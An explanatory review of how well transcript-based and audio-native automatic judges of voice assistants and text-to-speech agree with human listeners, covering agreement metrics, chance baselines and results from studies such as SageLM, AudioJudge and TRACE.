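# Transcript-based and audio-native judges of generated speech: how well each agrees with human listeners

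## What are the two kinds of judge, and how is their agreement with listeners measured?

An automatic speech judge is a program that rates spoken output in place of a human listener. It may rate voice assistants, which answer spoken requests aloud, or text-to-speech systems, which read a given text in a synthetic voice. Developers use the ratings mainly to rank systems, so they can learn whether a new version is better than the old one or which of a dozen assistants people would prefer. Human listeners remain the reference, but Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SageLM*, consider them too expensive and slow for the repeated, large-scale testing that development requires.

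The other use of judges is in training speech models. Some models learn from preference labels, records of which of two outputs is better, and a judge can produce those labels without anyone listening. Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Align-SLM* for a model that continues a spoken prompt. They sampled several continuations of each prompt, transcribed them with the speech recogniser Whisper-large-v2, and had a text model, Mistral 7B, score each transcript from 1 to 5 for how likely and meaningful it was. Continuations that scored 3 or more became "chosen" examples, unless they were repetitive, and those that scored 1 became "rejected" ones. The speech model then trained on the pairs by direct preference optimisation, a method that makes chosen outputs more probable relative to rejected ones. Training of this kind doesn't penalise flaws the judge can't detect, such as a bored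 voice when the judge receives only the words.

### One reply, two routes to a verdict

Suppose a user says her father is in hospital, and the assistant answers "I'm so sorry to hear that" in a flat, impersonal tone.

A cascaded judge works in two steps. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording, and a text language model receives the transcript together with the user's request and the rating criteria. The model then writes a short explanation and a verdict. The flatness in the voice is lost at the first step, because a warm reading of the same sentence would produce the same transcript. The model can tell that the assistant expressed sympathy in suitable words, but it has no information about the voice. It may still rate the voice if the prompt asks it to. Chandra, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing Between the Lines*, told their transcript-only judge to make its best guess on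 every dimension, since some of the information it needed might be missing.

The recogniser can also get the words wrong. Ge and colleagues describe a case in which Whisper substantially mis-transcribed replies from the speech model Kimi-Audio because of their speaking rate and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech). Working from the faulty transcripts, GPT-4o tended to favour the rival model, Qwen2.5-Omni. Human raters understood the words and judged the replies correctly.

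An audio-native judge works directly from the recording, without a transcript. An audio encoder converts the recording into a sequence of numerical vectors, an adapter fits these to the input of a language model, and the language model processes them alongside the written instructions. *AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the model three clips in turn (the spoken request, then the two replies under comparison) and asks for a written explanation and a label. The prompt instructs the model to rank a reply that claims to be excited but sounds flat below one that sounds excited. The level pitch of the condolence can therefore affect the verdict. But the encoder may discard the pitch, or the language model may attend mostly to the words, and only a comparison with listeners can show whether this happens.

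A hybrid judge reads a cue-annotated transcript. Chandra and colleagues ran separate programs over each reply and wrote the results next to its words: scores for about eight emotions, pitch and its variation, loudness, words per minute, and estimates of sound quality. For the flat condolence, such a record might show a "neutral" score near 1 and little variation in pitch, from which a text model could infer the tone. The model cannot recover anything the programs miss. One reason to use text is cost. On the 497 pairs of SpeakBench, a test set of spoken requests that call for particular vocal styles, the audio-native judge cost $12.53 to run with GPT-4o, the transcript-only judge $2.76 and the cue-annotated one $4.16.

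Text-based judging came first. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024), an early broad benchmark for voice assistants, used GPT-4o-mini to score open-ended answers from 1 to 5. Because some of the assistants could not speak, the judge received the text each assistant generated, not a transcript of its speech. Judging transcripts produced by a speech recogniser became the usual method soon after. In 2025 the benchmarks VocalBench and SOVA-Bench added measures of how the reply sounds, according to the survey of earlier work in *VoiceAssistant-Eval* (2025). Researchers also began to prompt general audio models as judges that year, and Manakul and colleagues tested GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026) still tests the same two commercial models, along with two open models and one purpose-trained judge, so even fairly recent results describe judges from 2025 or earlier.

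### What the raters rate

A listener may prefer a reply for its words or its sound, and papers separate these in slightly different ways. *Content* is what the reply says, including whether it is correct, complete and helpful. *Voice quality* is how clear, natural and free of artefacts the voice sounds, regardless of the words. *Delivery* is how the speaker says the words, including emotion, pace, emphasis and style; papers usually call this paralinguistics. *Fit* is whether the delivery suits the request or the user's situation. The condolence above has good content and may have excellent voice quality. Its flat delivery would suit a train timetable, but its fit is poor because the user is upset.

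Chandra and colleagues collect separate labels for content, voice quality and paralinguistics, then an overall label, and they cite telephone-industry listening standards that also keep the scales separate. Under their instructions, the paralinguistics label covers both fit (whether the reply picks up the emotion in the user's voice) and delivery (whether it expresses emotion properly). Manakul and colleagues divide the judge's task in a similar way. They prompt one model three times, for words, for paralinguistics and for speech quality, each time telling it to ignore everything else, and take a majority vote.

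Judges and listeners can give ratings in two formats. In a pairwise comparison, they receive two responses and pick the better one, or call a tie if the rules allow it. In a pointwise rating, they score one response, often from 1 to 5, and the average of listeners' scores for a clip is its mean opinion score (MOS). The format affects a judge's measured agreement with listeners. Manakul and colleagues tested GPT-4o-Audio (the December 2024 version) on three speech-quality datasets. When asked to compare two clips directly, it picked the one with the higher human score in 65.5 to 70.5% of pairs. When asked to score each clip separately, with no examples in the prompt, it gave that clip the higher score in 46.5 to 52.8% of pairs, which is about chance.

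Typed ties record whether two replies are equal because both are good or because both are bad, which a plain tie does not. Under Chandra and colleagues' rules, the rater first decides whether each reply is acceptable by itself. If only one is acceptable, it wins. If neither is, the rater labels the pair "both bad". If both are, the rater compares them and either names a winner or answers "both good".

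### Accuracy, half credit and kappa

The simplest measure of pair-level agreement is *accuracy*, the share of pairs on which the judge's label equals the human label. For $N$ pairs with human labels $y_i$ and judge labels $\hat{y}_i$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i],$$

where the term in the sum is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Accuracy punishes a judge equally for naming the wrong winner and for answering "tie" when listeners had a slight preference. *Half-credit agreement*, which Ge and colleagues take from an earlier text judge called PandaLM, is more lenient:

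$$\text{half-credit agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i,$$

with $a_i = 1$ for a match, 0 when judge and listeners name opposite winners, and 0.5 when one side says "tie" and the other names a winner. Ge and colleagues call this simply "agreement", which makes it easy to mistake for accuracy.

*Cohen's kappa* asks how much of the agreement goes beyond luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

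Here $p_o$ is the observed accuracy, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the listeners each chose A, B and tie as often as they actually did, but without regard to the pair. $p_e$ is calculated by multiplying the judge's share of each label by the listeners' share of that label, then adding the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

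Ten invented pairs show how much the three can differ. The last column gives the half credit a judge would get by always answering "tie".

| Pair | Listeners | Judge | Match | Half credit | Always "tie" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A | A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | A | B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | A | tie | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | B | B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | B | B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
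| 7 | B | A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | tie | tie | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | tie | A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | tie | tie | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **6** | **7** | **6.5** |

The judge's accuracy is 60% and its half-credit agreement is 70%. The judge and the listeners each answer A four times, B three times and "tie" three times, so $p_e = 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.34$, and $\kappa = (0.60 - 0.34)/(1 - 0.34) \approx 0.39$. A judge that always answers "tie" scores 30% on accuracy and 0 on kappa, but 65% on half-credit agreement, five points below this judge.

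In general, a judge that always answers "tie" scores 0.5 on every pair with a human winner and 1 on every human tie, so its half-credit agreement is 50% plus half the share of human ties, and never below 50%. Some published judges score lower than that. When Ge and colleagues paired Whisper with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B as a text judge, half-credit agreement was between 47.8 and 49.4% on the four content ratings they used. Their stronger cascade, Whisper with GPT-4o, averaged 61.3% accuracy and 75.4% half-credit agreement. The 14-point gap implies that on about 28% of pairs, either the judge or the listeners called a tie, but not both.

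### Chance levels and constant answers

A judge that guesses evenly among the labels has an expected accuracy of 50% with two labels (A or B), 33.3% with three (A, B or tie) and 25% with four (A, B, both good or both bad). A score of 55% is therefore only slightly better than guessing with two labels, but much better with four. With half credit, guessing evenly among three labels earns an expected 50% when listeners never choose a tie, and more as listeners choose ties more often.

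Papers usually report the accuracy of guessing evenly among the labels as their baseline, which can make a judge look far better than it is. A stricter test is the *constant-answer baseline*, the score from always giving whichever single label is right most often. When Chandra and colleagues relabelled SpeakBench, 383 of the 497 pairs came out as "both bad" on paralinguistics, so always answering "both bad" would score 77.1%, against an official chance level of 25%. On the overall labels of S2S-Arena, a second set of paired spoken replies, the same answer would be right for 181 of 314 pairs, or 57.6%. An accuracy of 50% would therefore be poor on either set of labels. A judge that scores below the constant-answer baseline may still be picking up something, and kappa can help show this because any constant answer has a kappa of 0.

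### Correlation

For scores on a scale, researchers use correlation. The *Pearson correlation* between judge scores $x_i$ and listener scores $z_i$ is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(z_i - \bar{z})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (z_i - \bar{z})^2}},$$

where the bars denote averages. It reaches 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. The *Spearman correlation* is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. With $n$ items, no ties, and $d_i$ as the difference between an item's two ranks, it simplifies to

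$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Suppose listeners give four systems average scores of 4.5, 4.0, 3.0 and 1.5, and a judge gives them 3.2, 3.1, 3.0 and 1.0. The order is the same, so $\rho = 1$, but $r$ is about 0.92 because the judge scores the top three systems almost equally. Neither measure reflects that the judge scores three of the four systems lower than listeners do.

Spearman correlation suits rankings of systems, and Manakul and colleagues use it to compare rankings of 13 assistants. A high correlation between those rankings is little evidence that a judge agrees with listeners on single pairs. Spearman is less reliable for single clips. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that if raters score 100 items on a five-point scale, at least 20 must share a score, and statisticians dispute how rank correlations should handle so many ties.

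### Listeners as the yardstick

All of these measures treat the human label as correct, but listeners often disagree with each other. *Human–human agreement* measures how often two people give the same label to an item. In *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026), 13 listeners chose between two written captions for each of 100 items, and two listeners agreed 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. People also don't always match labels set by others. Two annotators recruited by Manakul and colleagues for their six audio tasks matched the existing labels in 69.5 to 83.0% of pairs. In *ParaPairAudioBench*, human accuracy on one criterion was 66.7% for pairs with a real difference and 38.7% for pairs whose correct answer was "tie".

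Agreement between human raters needs the same correction for chance as a judge's score. On SpeakBench, Chandra and colleagues report that two raters agreed on 82% of pairs for paralinguistics and 60% for voice quality. Much of the paralinguistics agreement would be expected by chance, because most of those labels are "both bad". Kappa, which corrects for chance, is roughly 0.53 for paralinguistics and 0.46 for voice quality, assuming that the pairs rated twice have the same mix of labels as the full set and that the winners split evenly between the two positions.

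A judge can easily agree with people more closely than people agree with each other, because it is usually compared with the majority or average of several raters, which cancels much of their individual error. Suppose every listener independently picks the better of two clips with probability 0.8. Two listeners then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. The majority of 13 such listeners is right more than 99% of the time, so a judge exactly as good as one listener will match the majority on about 80% of pairs, 12 points above the rate at which two listeners agree. Real listeners share some of their errors and real pairs vary in difficulty, so the actual gap will differ. A fairer comparison measures both the judge and one held-out listener against the majority of the other listeners.

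Elangovan and colleagues show that a judge can appear to match humans overall yet fall short on the items where humans agree. They used text data, several thousand sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset, each with five human labels for whether one sentence follows from the other. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, and the measure was Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for more than two raters. Over all items, the humans' agreement with each other was 0.70 and the judge's agreement with their majority was 0.72. On the 58% of items where all five humans gave the same label, human agreement was 1.00 by definition and the judge's was 0.83. On the most disputed 16%, human agreement was 0.04 and the judge's was 0.37. These disputed items raised the judge's overall result to the human level. Even a random labeller gains from such items, because when two people disagree about an item,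 a third label cannot agree with them less than they agree with each other. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's agreement separately for items where the raters agreed and items where they disagreed.

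## When only the words matter, does a judge gain by listening?

A cascaded judge should do best on content, because a correct transcript contains everything it has to assess. An audio-native judge can still do better if it makes out words that the recogniser gets wrong. It can also do worse, because it has to understand the speech and assess the answer at the same time, and developers train language models on far more text than speech.

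### The same models with text, sound and transcripts

Manakul and colleagues gave the same conversations to the same models in three forms. They started with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a question, read replies from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. They kept the two-turn conversations and had GPT-4o-mini remove any unsuited to speech, which left about 7,800 comparisons. A text-to-speech system then voiced the questions and replies in voices picked at random from a set of twelve.

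Each judge read the original text, heard the synthetic speech, or read a transcript of the speech made by Whisper-base, one of the smallest Whisper models. The prompt for the spoken version told the judge to consider only the content and ignore the voice. The table gives each judge's accuracy, in per cent, at choosing between A, B and a tie.

| Judge | Original text | Audio | Whisper-base transcript | Audio minus transcript |
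|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.3 | 52.1 | 47.9 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.8 | 55.0 | 51.8 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 56.8 | 56.1 | 53.1 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o-Audio (December 2024) | 57.3 | 55.6 | 53.0 | 2.6 |
| Typhoon2-Audio | 44.4 | 42.9 | – | – |
| Qwen2-Audio | 34.9 | 32.9 | – | – |

About 20% of the votes are ties, so a judge that always picked the first reply would score roughly 40% if the winners were split evenly between the two positions. The commercial models score well above that but still disagree with the voters on more than four pairs in ten.

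All four commercial models did best with the original text. Their results were 0.2 to 1.7 points lower with the audio and 3.7 to 4.4 points lower with the transcript. A perfect recogniser would reproduce the original text, apart from its formatting. The cascaded judge's deficit therefore comes from transcript errors, and a better recogniser should reduce it. With a perfect recogniser, the cascaded judge would probably match the audio-native judge or do slightly better.

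Whisper-base is also weaker than the recognisers in later studies. Ge and colleagues used whisper-large-v3-turbo, and *SDiaReward* (2026), which trains an audio-native judge, used Whisper large-v3 in its cascaded baseline. The gap of 2.6 to 4.2 points therefore probably overstates what listening would add today.

Manakul and colleagues report that audio was significantly better than the transcript for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not for Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o-Audio. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. The gap between audio and transcript is larger for Gemini 2.0 Flash than for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With 7,800 pairs, the standard error of the difference between two such percentages is about 0.8 points, so even GPT-4o-Audio's 2.6-point gap would normally be significant.

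The tests may instead concern system-level correlation, which compares the judge's ranking of the chatbots with the voters' ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation was 0.973 with audio and 0.920 with transcripts, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's was 0.970 and 0.895. GPT-4o-Audio's was 0.97 with both. If that reading is right, transcription errors reduced all four models' accuracy on single pairs, but only two of them ranked the chatbots clearly worse from transcripts than from audio.

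The two open models, Qwen2-Audio and Typhoon2-Audio, were poor judges even when they read the original text. Manakul and colleagues call their drop from text to audio substantial, but it was only 2.0 and 1.5 points, about the same as GPT-4o-Audio's. Their accuracy fell sharply only when they had to speak the verdict instead of writing it, to 6.0% for Qwen2-Audio and 10.0% for Typhoon2-Audio. Guessing would give 33%, so many of the spoken answers probably contained no usable label. GPT-4o-Audio's accuracy fell by 2.3 points when it spoke its verdicts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's did not fall.

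The human votes came from people who read the replies. A reader can skim a long answer or go back to a step in a list, while a listener hears each sentence once, so the two might prefer different replies. The experiment therefore measures how well a judge that hears speech reproduces readers' preferences. Chandra and colleagues instead used labels from people who had listened, and their transcript-only judge matched or beat the audio-native one overall. The next section examines that result.

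The speech was also clean and synthetic. To test harder conditions, Manakul and colleagues added white noise until it was almost as strong as the speech (a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 dB). Between 73 and 93% of GPT-4o-Audio's verdicts stayed the same, depending on the type of verdict. They tested only the audio-native judge with added noise, so the result doesn't show whether a recogniser would have worked as well.

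### Training a judge to listen

Manakul and colleagues used general-purpose models and changed only the prompts. Ge and colleagues trained an audio-native judge, SageLM, specifically to compare spoken replies. It takes the user's request as text and two replies as audio, then writes a verdict with an explanation for one criterion at a time. They built it from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that accepts speech.

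Human preference labels for speech are scarce, so Ge and colleagues adapted a text dataset, UltraFeedback. It contains 64,000 instructions, each with four replies from language models. GPT-4 had scored every reply for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following, and had explained its scores. Ge and colleagues removed mathematics, code and multilingual items, voiced the remaining replies with seven text-to-speech systems, and converted the scores into pairwise labels. This produced 316,544 training examples about content. They made another 4,270 examples about the voice, covering emotion, gender and cartoon characters.

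Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to judge content. This made it worse at judging voices, so the second stage taught it to judge voices, with content examples mixed in so that it would still judge content well. In both stages, the model learned to produce the explanation as well as the label. Ge and colleagues had also tried reinforcement learning, with rewards for an accurate score and a correctly formatted answer. They examined 100 of the resulting judgements by hand, and in 39 of them the explanation contradicted the score.

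The content test has 728 items. The figures below are averages over the four criteria.

| Judge | Input | Accuracy (%) | Half-credit agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Whisper transcript | 61.3 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Whisper transcript | 48.6 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Whisper transcript | 32.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Audio | 38.7 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B after the same training | Audio | 69.9 | 81.9 |
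| SageLM (trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B) | Audio | 71.3 | 82.8 |

SageLM beats the GPT-4o cascade by 7.4 points of half-credit agreement, but the two judges differ in more than their access to audio. GPT-4o was only prompted, while SageLM was trained on more than 300,000 labels produced in the same way as the test labels. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, but it is almost certainly far larger than SageLM. Without a baseline text model trained on transcripts of the same examples, we can't tell how much of the 7.4 points comes from the audio and how much from training. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter version of SageLM scored only 54.5% even with audio, which suggests that training matters a great deal.

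Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, one of two untrained models that Ge and colleagues tested both ways, scored 8 points higher with audio than with transcripts. But its transcript score was lower than it would have earned by always answering "tie", so it must often have named the wrong winner or failed to give a usable answer. Ge and colleagues attribute this poor result to the model's small size and limited ability to follow instructions. The 8-point difference may therefore have more to do with how the model handles a long text prompt than with recognition errors.

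The labels began as GPT-4's ratings of written replies, before any of the speech existed. People then checked that the order of each pair matched human preferences, but someone who checks an existing label will probably accept some close calls that they would have decided differently on their own. So SageLM's 82.8% is best understood as agreement with GPT-4's judgements after human correction.

### When transcription errors change the winner

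The dataset was also unusually easy for Whisper. Ge and colleagues had discarded clips with a high word error rate, which is roughly the number of mistakes in a transcript divided by the number of words in the correct text. The limit was 20% for replies under 400 words and stricter for longer ones. The filter removed badly synthesised speech, but also the clips on which a cascaded judge was most likely to fail.

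They then tested the judges on the actual output of two voice assistants, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, which had answered general requests from the AlpacaEval part of VoiceBench. Human annotators compared the replies. SageLM reached 87.97% half-credit agreement with the annotators and 81.01% accuracy. Whisper with GPT-4o reached 69.30% agreement and 53.80% accuracy, well below its results on the filtered clips.

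Ge and colleagues trace the gap to Whisper's errors on Kimi-Audio's speech. In the one example they give in full, the user had asked for ways to deal with stress. Whisper's transcript of Kimi-Audio's answer includes "Get moving for many exercises" and "Focus on the most unrun", and ends with advice about a "self-care bake". Qwen2.5-Omni's transcript reads smoothly, although it includes the statement that exercise releases endorphins "which make you feel bad". GPT-4o favoured Qwen2.5-Omni. In this example, Ge and colleagues attribute the errors to Kimi-Audio's hoarse voice rather than its speaking rate and prosody.

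Errors of this kind do more damage than those in Manakul and colleagues' experiment. That experiment used one text-to-speech system and randomly chosen voices for every chatbot, so a garbled word was about as likely to count against one chatbot as another. Here, the recogniser had trouble transcribing one assistant's voice, so its errors would repeatedly favour the same rival. A cascaded judge could therefore rank two systems wrongly, however many pairs it compared.

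It is less clear how much of the gap these errors explain. The two measures imply that GPT-4o picked the opposite winner from the annotators on about 15% of pairs, and that on another 31% only one of the two called a tie. For SageLM, the figures are about 5% and 14%. Most of the difference in accuracy therefore comes from disagreements over ties. Bad transcripts could have caused some of these too, but others may reflect differences in when GPT-4o and the annotators call a tie, and SageLM's training could have brought its use of ties closer to the annotators'. Giving GPT-4o corrected transcripts of the same replies would separate the two causes.

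A developer who has the text that each assistant was given to speak can give it to the judge and avoid recognition errors. But the judge can then no longer penalise words that the assistant dropped, or mispronounced so badly that no listener could understand them.

### Why written rubrics raise agreement

Text judges agree closely with people on a benchmark that uses the assistant's own text. For *Audio MultiChallenge*, Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025) recorded 452 conversations in which 47 people spoke naturally to an AI model, hesitating and changing their minds. The model under test receives the conversation and answers the last turn. A text judge reads the answer and marks it against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no requirements written for that conversation.

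In one of the conversations, a woman books a resort, changes her departure date, considers another island and finally decides to leave on the Monday before Thanksgiving. The rubric's two items require the answer to give Friday 14 November as the check-in date at the resort she first chose and Monday 24 November as the check-out date.

Gosai and colleagues had people grade responses from GPT-4o Audio Preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 1,712 rubric items, then gave the same task to six text models. Cohen's kappa between the models' grades and the human grades ranged from 0.765 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.873 for o4-mini, and GPT-5 mini reached 0.870. The study's judge agreed with the human graders 93% of the time.

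These figures are much higher than those for choosing the better of two replies, largely because the rubric writer has already done the difficult part by working out the correct dates and deciding that they were what mattered. The judge only has to check whether the answer contains them. In an open comparison, one rater may reasonably prefer a short correct answer and another a fuller answer with a small mistake. A yes-or-no item leaves little room for such differences in taste, and it has no tie option.

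Agreement on single items also overstates agreement on whole answers, because an assistant passes only if it meets every requirement. With about 3.8 items per conversation, if the judge and the human grader agreed on 93% of items and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on every item in only about 76% of conversations. They would agree on the final pass or fail more often, since a disagreement about one item doesn't change the result when both fail the answer on another.

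A reference answer also simplifies the judge's task. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) compared several text judges with human grading on 93 answers to questions about audio. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, agreed with the human grade on 88 of them. Inspecting the disagreements had also revealed two faulty reference answers, which explained some of the judges' apparent errors.

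The same work shows that grading against a reference can count harmless rewording as an error. "Thirty-two degrees Celsius" was marked wrong when the reference was "32 °C", and so was "oxygen therapy" when the reference was "oxygen supplementation". The problem affected the cascaded system under test most, because transcribing its spoken answers changed their wording more often. A judge that compares meanings could accept such changes, but it could not recover the original answer if the recogniser replaced a sentence with a different one that still made sense.

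### Stronger recognisers and newer models

Two later studies vary the quality of the transcript or the model, though neither repeats Manakul and colleagues' comparison exactly. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) tested judges of harmful content in spoken dialogues. They created 24,000 harmful versions of 100 harmless dialogues by having GPT-4o rewrite one turn at a time to introduce content such as threats or harassment, at five levels of severity. The judges scored each dialogue for safety from the audio, a transcript or both. The transcript was either the true text or the output of Whisper-Large or Whisper-Base.

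Ivry and Watanabe found that the sound provided evidence beyond the words, but adding it to a transcript didn't help every model and sometimes interfered with a judgement that the text alone supported. They mainly measured whether a judge's safety score falls when harmful content appears, and whether it falls further for worse content. They used people only to check the material. Five raters listened to 160 of the dialogues with the text in front of them, and their safe-or-unsafe decisions matched the intended labels with an average kappa of 0.84.

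Gosai and colleagues provide indirect evidence with a strong recogniser and a newer model. They gave Gemini models either the recorded conversation or a Whisper-large-v3 transcript and asked them to answer the user, not to judge a reply. On 385 conversations that did not depend on background sounds, tone of voice or interruptions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed 55.6% with audio and 49.9% with transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did better with audio (47.5% against 45.2%), but Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on did better with transcripts (45.7% against 41.6%). So even with a good recogniser, the better input depends on the model. The speech in this test was full of self-corrections and hesitations, so audio may help less with the fluent synthetic voices that judges usually hear.

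In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) compared one kind of judge, using GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, with people on customer-service conversations in telecoms and retail. They scored the same conversations under three evaluation set-ups and found that the judges' reliability depended on both the set-up and the quality being rated. They recommend keeping human evaluators for ratings that depend heavily on context.

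*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) evaluates three audio-native judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro, on conversations in which both sides can talk at once. Three trained raters and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 209 recordings on eight dimensions. On five of these, the judge's rank correlation with the raters was within 0.07 of the raters' correlation with each other. On six of the eight, the judge's score was within one point of the raters' average for 60 to 92% of recordings. The study also recommends that developers recheck scores against human ratings when they switch to a newer judge model, since two models can rank conversations alike while one scores them all higher.

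## Which judge comes closer to listeners' overall preference?

People who choose between two spoken replies weigh both the words and the voice, so an audio-native judge should have a bigger advantage on overall preference than on content alone. In January 2026, Chandra and colleagues published a direct comparison of an audio-native judge, a transcript-only judge and their own method, TRACE, in which a text model reads a cue-annotated transcript. All three judged the same pairs of replies using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025.

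The audio and transcript judges scored within two points of each other on both test sets. TRACE scored higher than both, but on one set most of its lead depends on a rule for combining its ratings.

### Two sets of paired replies

Manakul and colleagues built SpeakBench from 82 spoken instructions that a system can't satisfy with words alone. Some require changes of pace, pitch or volume, such as a countdown from ten to one that speeds up towards the end. Others require an accent, a bedtime story in a whisper, or a whistled tune. Thirteen systems responded, some by generating speech directly and others by writing a reply and passing it to a separate text-to-speech program. Four annotators made 508 comparisons between random pairs of replies, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. Chandra and colleagues excluded the pairs that had served as examples in the earlier study's prompts, leaving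 497 comparisons.

The other set comes from *S2S-Arena, Evaluating Speech2Speech Protocols on Instruction Following with Paralinguistic Information* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) and covers education, companionship, entertainment and medical advice. In some of its tasks, the right answer depends on the user's voice. In one, a child asks how to plan the day if it rains, and the system has to detect that the speaker is a child and suggest suitable activities. Other tasks require the system to say a tongue twister at three speeds, or to make a happy message sound equally happy in Chinese. The raters were native Mandarin speakers with good English, and they had to pick a winner every time. Chandra and colleagues used the 314 comparisons in English.

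### A transcript was enough to match the original labels

Chandra and colleagues first tested the audio and transcript judges against the labels that came with the two datasets, both designed to test how speech sounds. The transcript judge did at least as well as the audio judge on both. It matched 59.8% of the labels on SpeakBench, compared with 51.4% for the audio judge, and 78.8% on S2S-Arena, compared with 78.6%.

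Chandra and colleagues blame the labels, which they call "hackable". A single overall label doesn't record whether a reply won for its words or its voice. If neither reply conveys the requested emotion, a rater who has to name a winner must choose on some other basis, and the words are an obvious one. SpeakBench allows ties, but a tie could mean that both replies were excellent or that both were useless. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the labels give too much weight to content and too little to delivery.

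The prompts may also explain part of the SpeakBench result, because only the audio judge's prompt included an instruction to use "tie" sparingly. The published agreement between old and new labels implies that about 180 of the 497 original SpeakBench labels, or 36%, were ties, so a judge that never answered "tie" could have scored at most 64%. The instruction could account for much of the audio judge's 8-point deficit. On S2S-Arena, where no label is a tie, the audio judge had almost no deficit.

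Jiang and colleagues reported an apparently strong result for audio-native judges. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the audio of 432 comparisons, and it agreed with the human winner 82.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.66. Two human raters had agreed on 83.7% of the pairs that both rated. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge about 1,000 further comparisons. They didn't test a transcript judge, but in the results above, one did as well as an audio judge on the English part of their data. High agreement with these labels is therefore weak evidence that a judge is using the sound.

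### Relabelling the pairs

Chandra and colleagues therefore relabelled both datasets. Two students, both native English speakers, took one dataset each and labelled it twice. On the first pass, they gave only an overall label, to record their immediate impression. On the second, they labelled content, then voice quality, then paralinguistics (which covers both delivery and fit), before giving an overall label.

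For every label on the second pass, the rater used typed ties, deciding whether each reply was acceptable before comparing the two.

One SpeakBench instruction asks for the alphabet in the deep, authoritative voice of a film-trailer narrator. Gemini 2.0 Flash recited it in a deep, human-sounding voice. A system that combined GPT-4o with text-to-speech used a robotic voice and read part of its own stage directions aloud, then added a mock trailer line about letters never being the same again. The rater judged the content of both replies good and preferred Gemini's overall. The transcript judge preferred the GPT-4o reply, which does look more entertaining on paper. The audio judge also preferred the GPT-4o reply, even though its input included the robotic voice, while TRACE preferred Gemini's, as the rater did.

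Relabelling rarely switched the winner. Among pairs that had a winner under both the old and new labels, the winner was the same in 94.2% of SpeakBench pairs and 92.9% of S2S-Arena pairs. The main change on S2S-Arena was that most pairs with a winner no longer had one. Of the 314 pairs that originally had a winner, 181 were relabelled "both bad" and 20 "both good".

The audio judge did no better than the transcript judge on the new labels, which suggests that the old labels' bias towards content was not the only reason the transcript judge had done about as well on them.

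### Results on the new labels

For this test, Chandra and colleagues gave all the judges the same main instructions and asked them to rate each pair on three dimensions. A fixed rule then combined the three ratings into an overall verdict. The table shows percentage accuracy at choosing among four possible labels. The constant-answer column is calculated from the published label counts, assuming that winners split evenly between first and second position.

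| Labels | Constant answer | Audio judge | Transcript judge | TRACE | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SpeakBench** | | | | | |
| Content | 29.5 | 62.5 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 76.0 |
| Voice quality | 29.0 | 45.6 | 39.8 | 50.4 | 60.0 |
| Paralinguistics | 77.1 | 21.4 | 29.8 | 39.6 | 82.0 |
| Overall | 36.8 | 61.1 | 62.7 | 68.6 | 60.0 |
| **S2S-Arena** | | | | | |
| Content | 25.6 | 58.9 | 57.0 | 58.0 | 73.3 |
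| Voice quality | 51.6 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 51.6 | 48.3 |
| Paralinguistics | 55.1 | 37.7 | 35.4 | 48.1 | 75.0 |
| Overall | 57.6 | 47.5 | 45.9 | 57.0 | 75.0 |

Even with better labels, the audio judge did not pull ahead of the transcript judge. Overall, it was 1.6 points behind on SpeakBench and 1.6 points ahead on S2S-Arena. The 95% confidence intervals extend four to six points either side of each score, so neither difference means much. The lack of an advantage suggests that the audio judge made little use of the audio.

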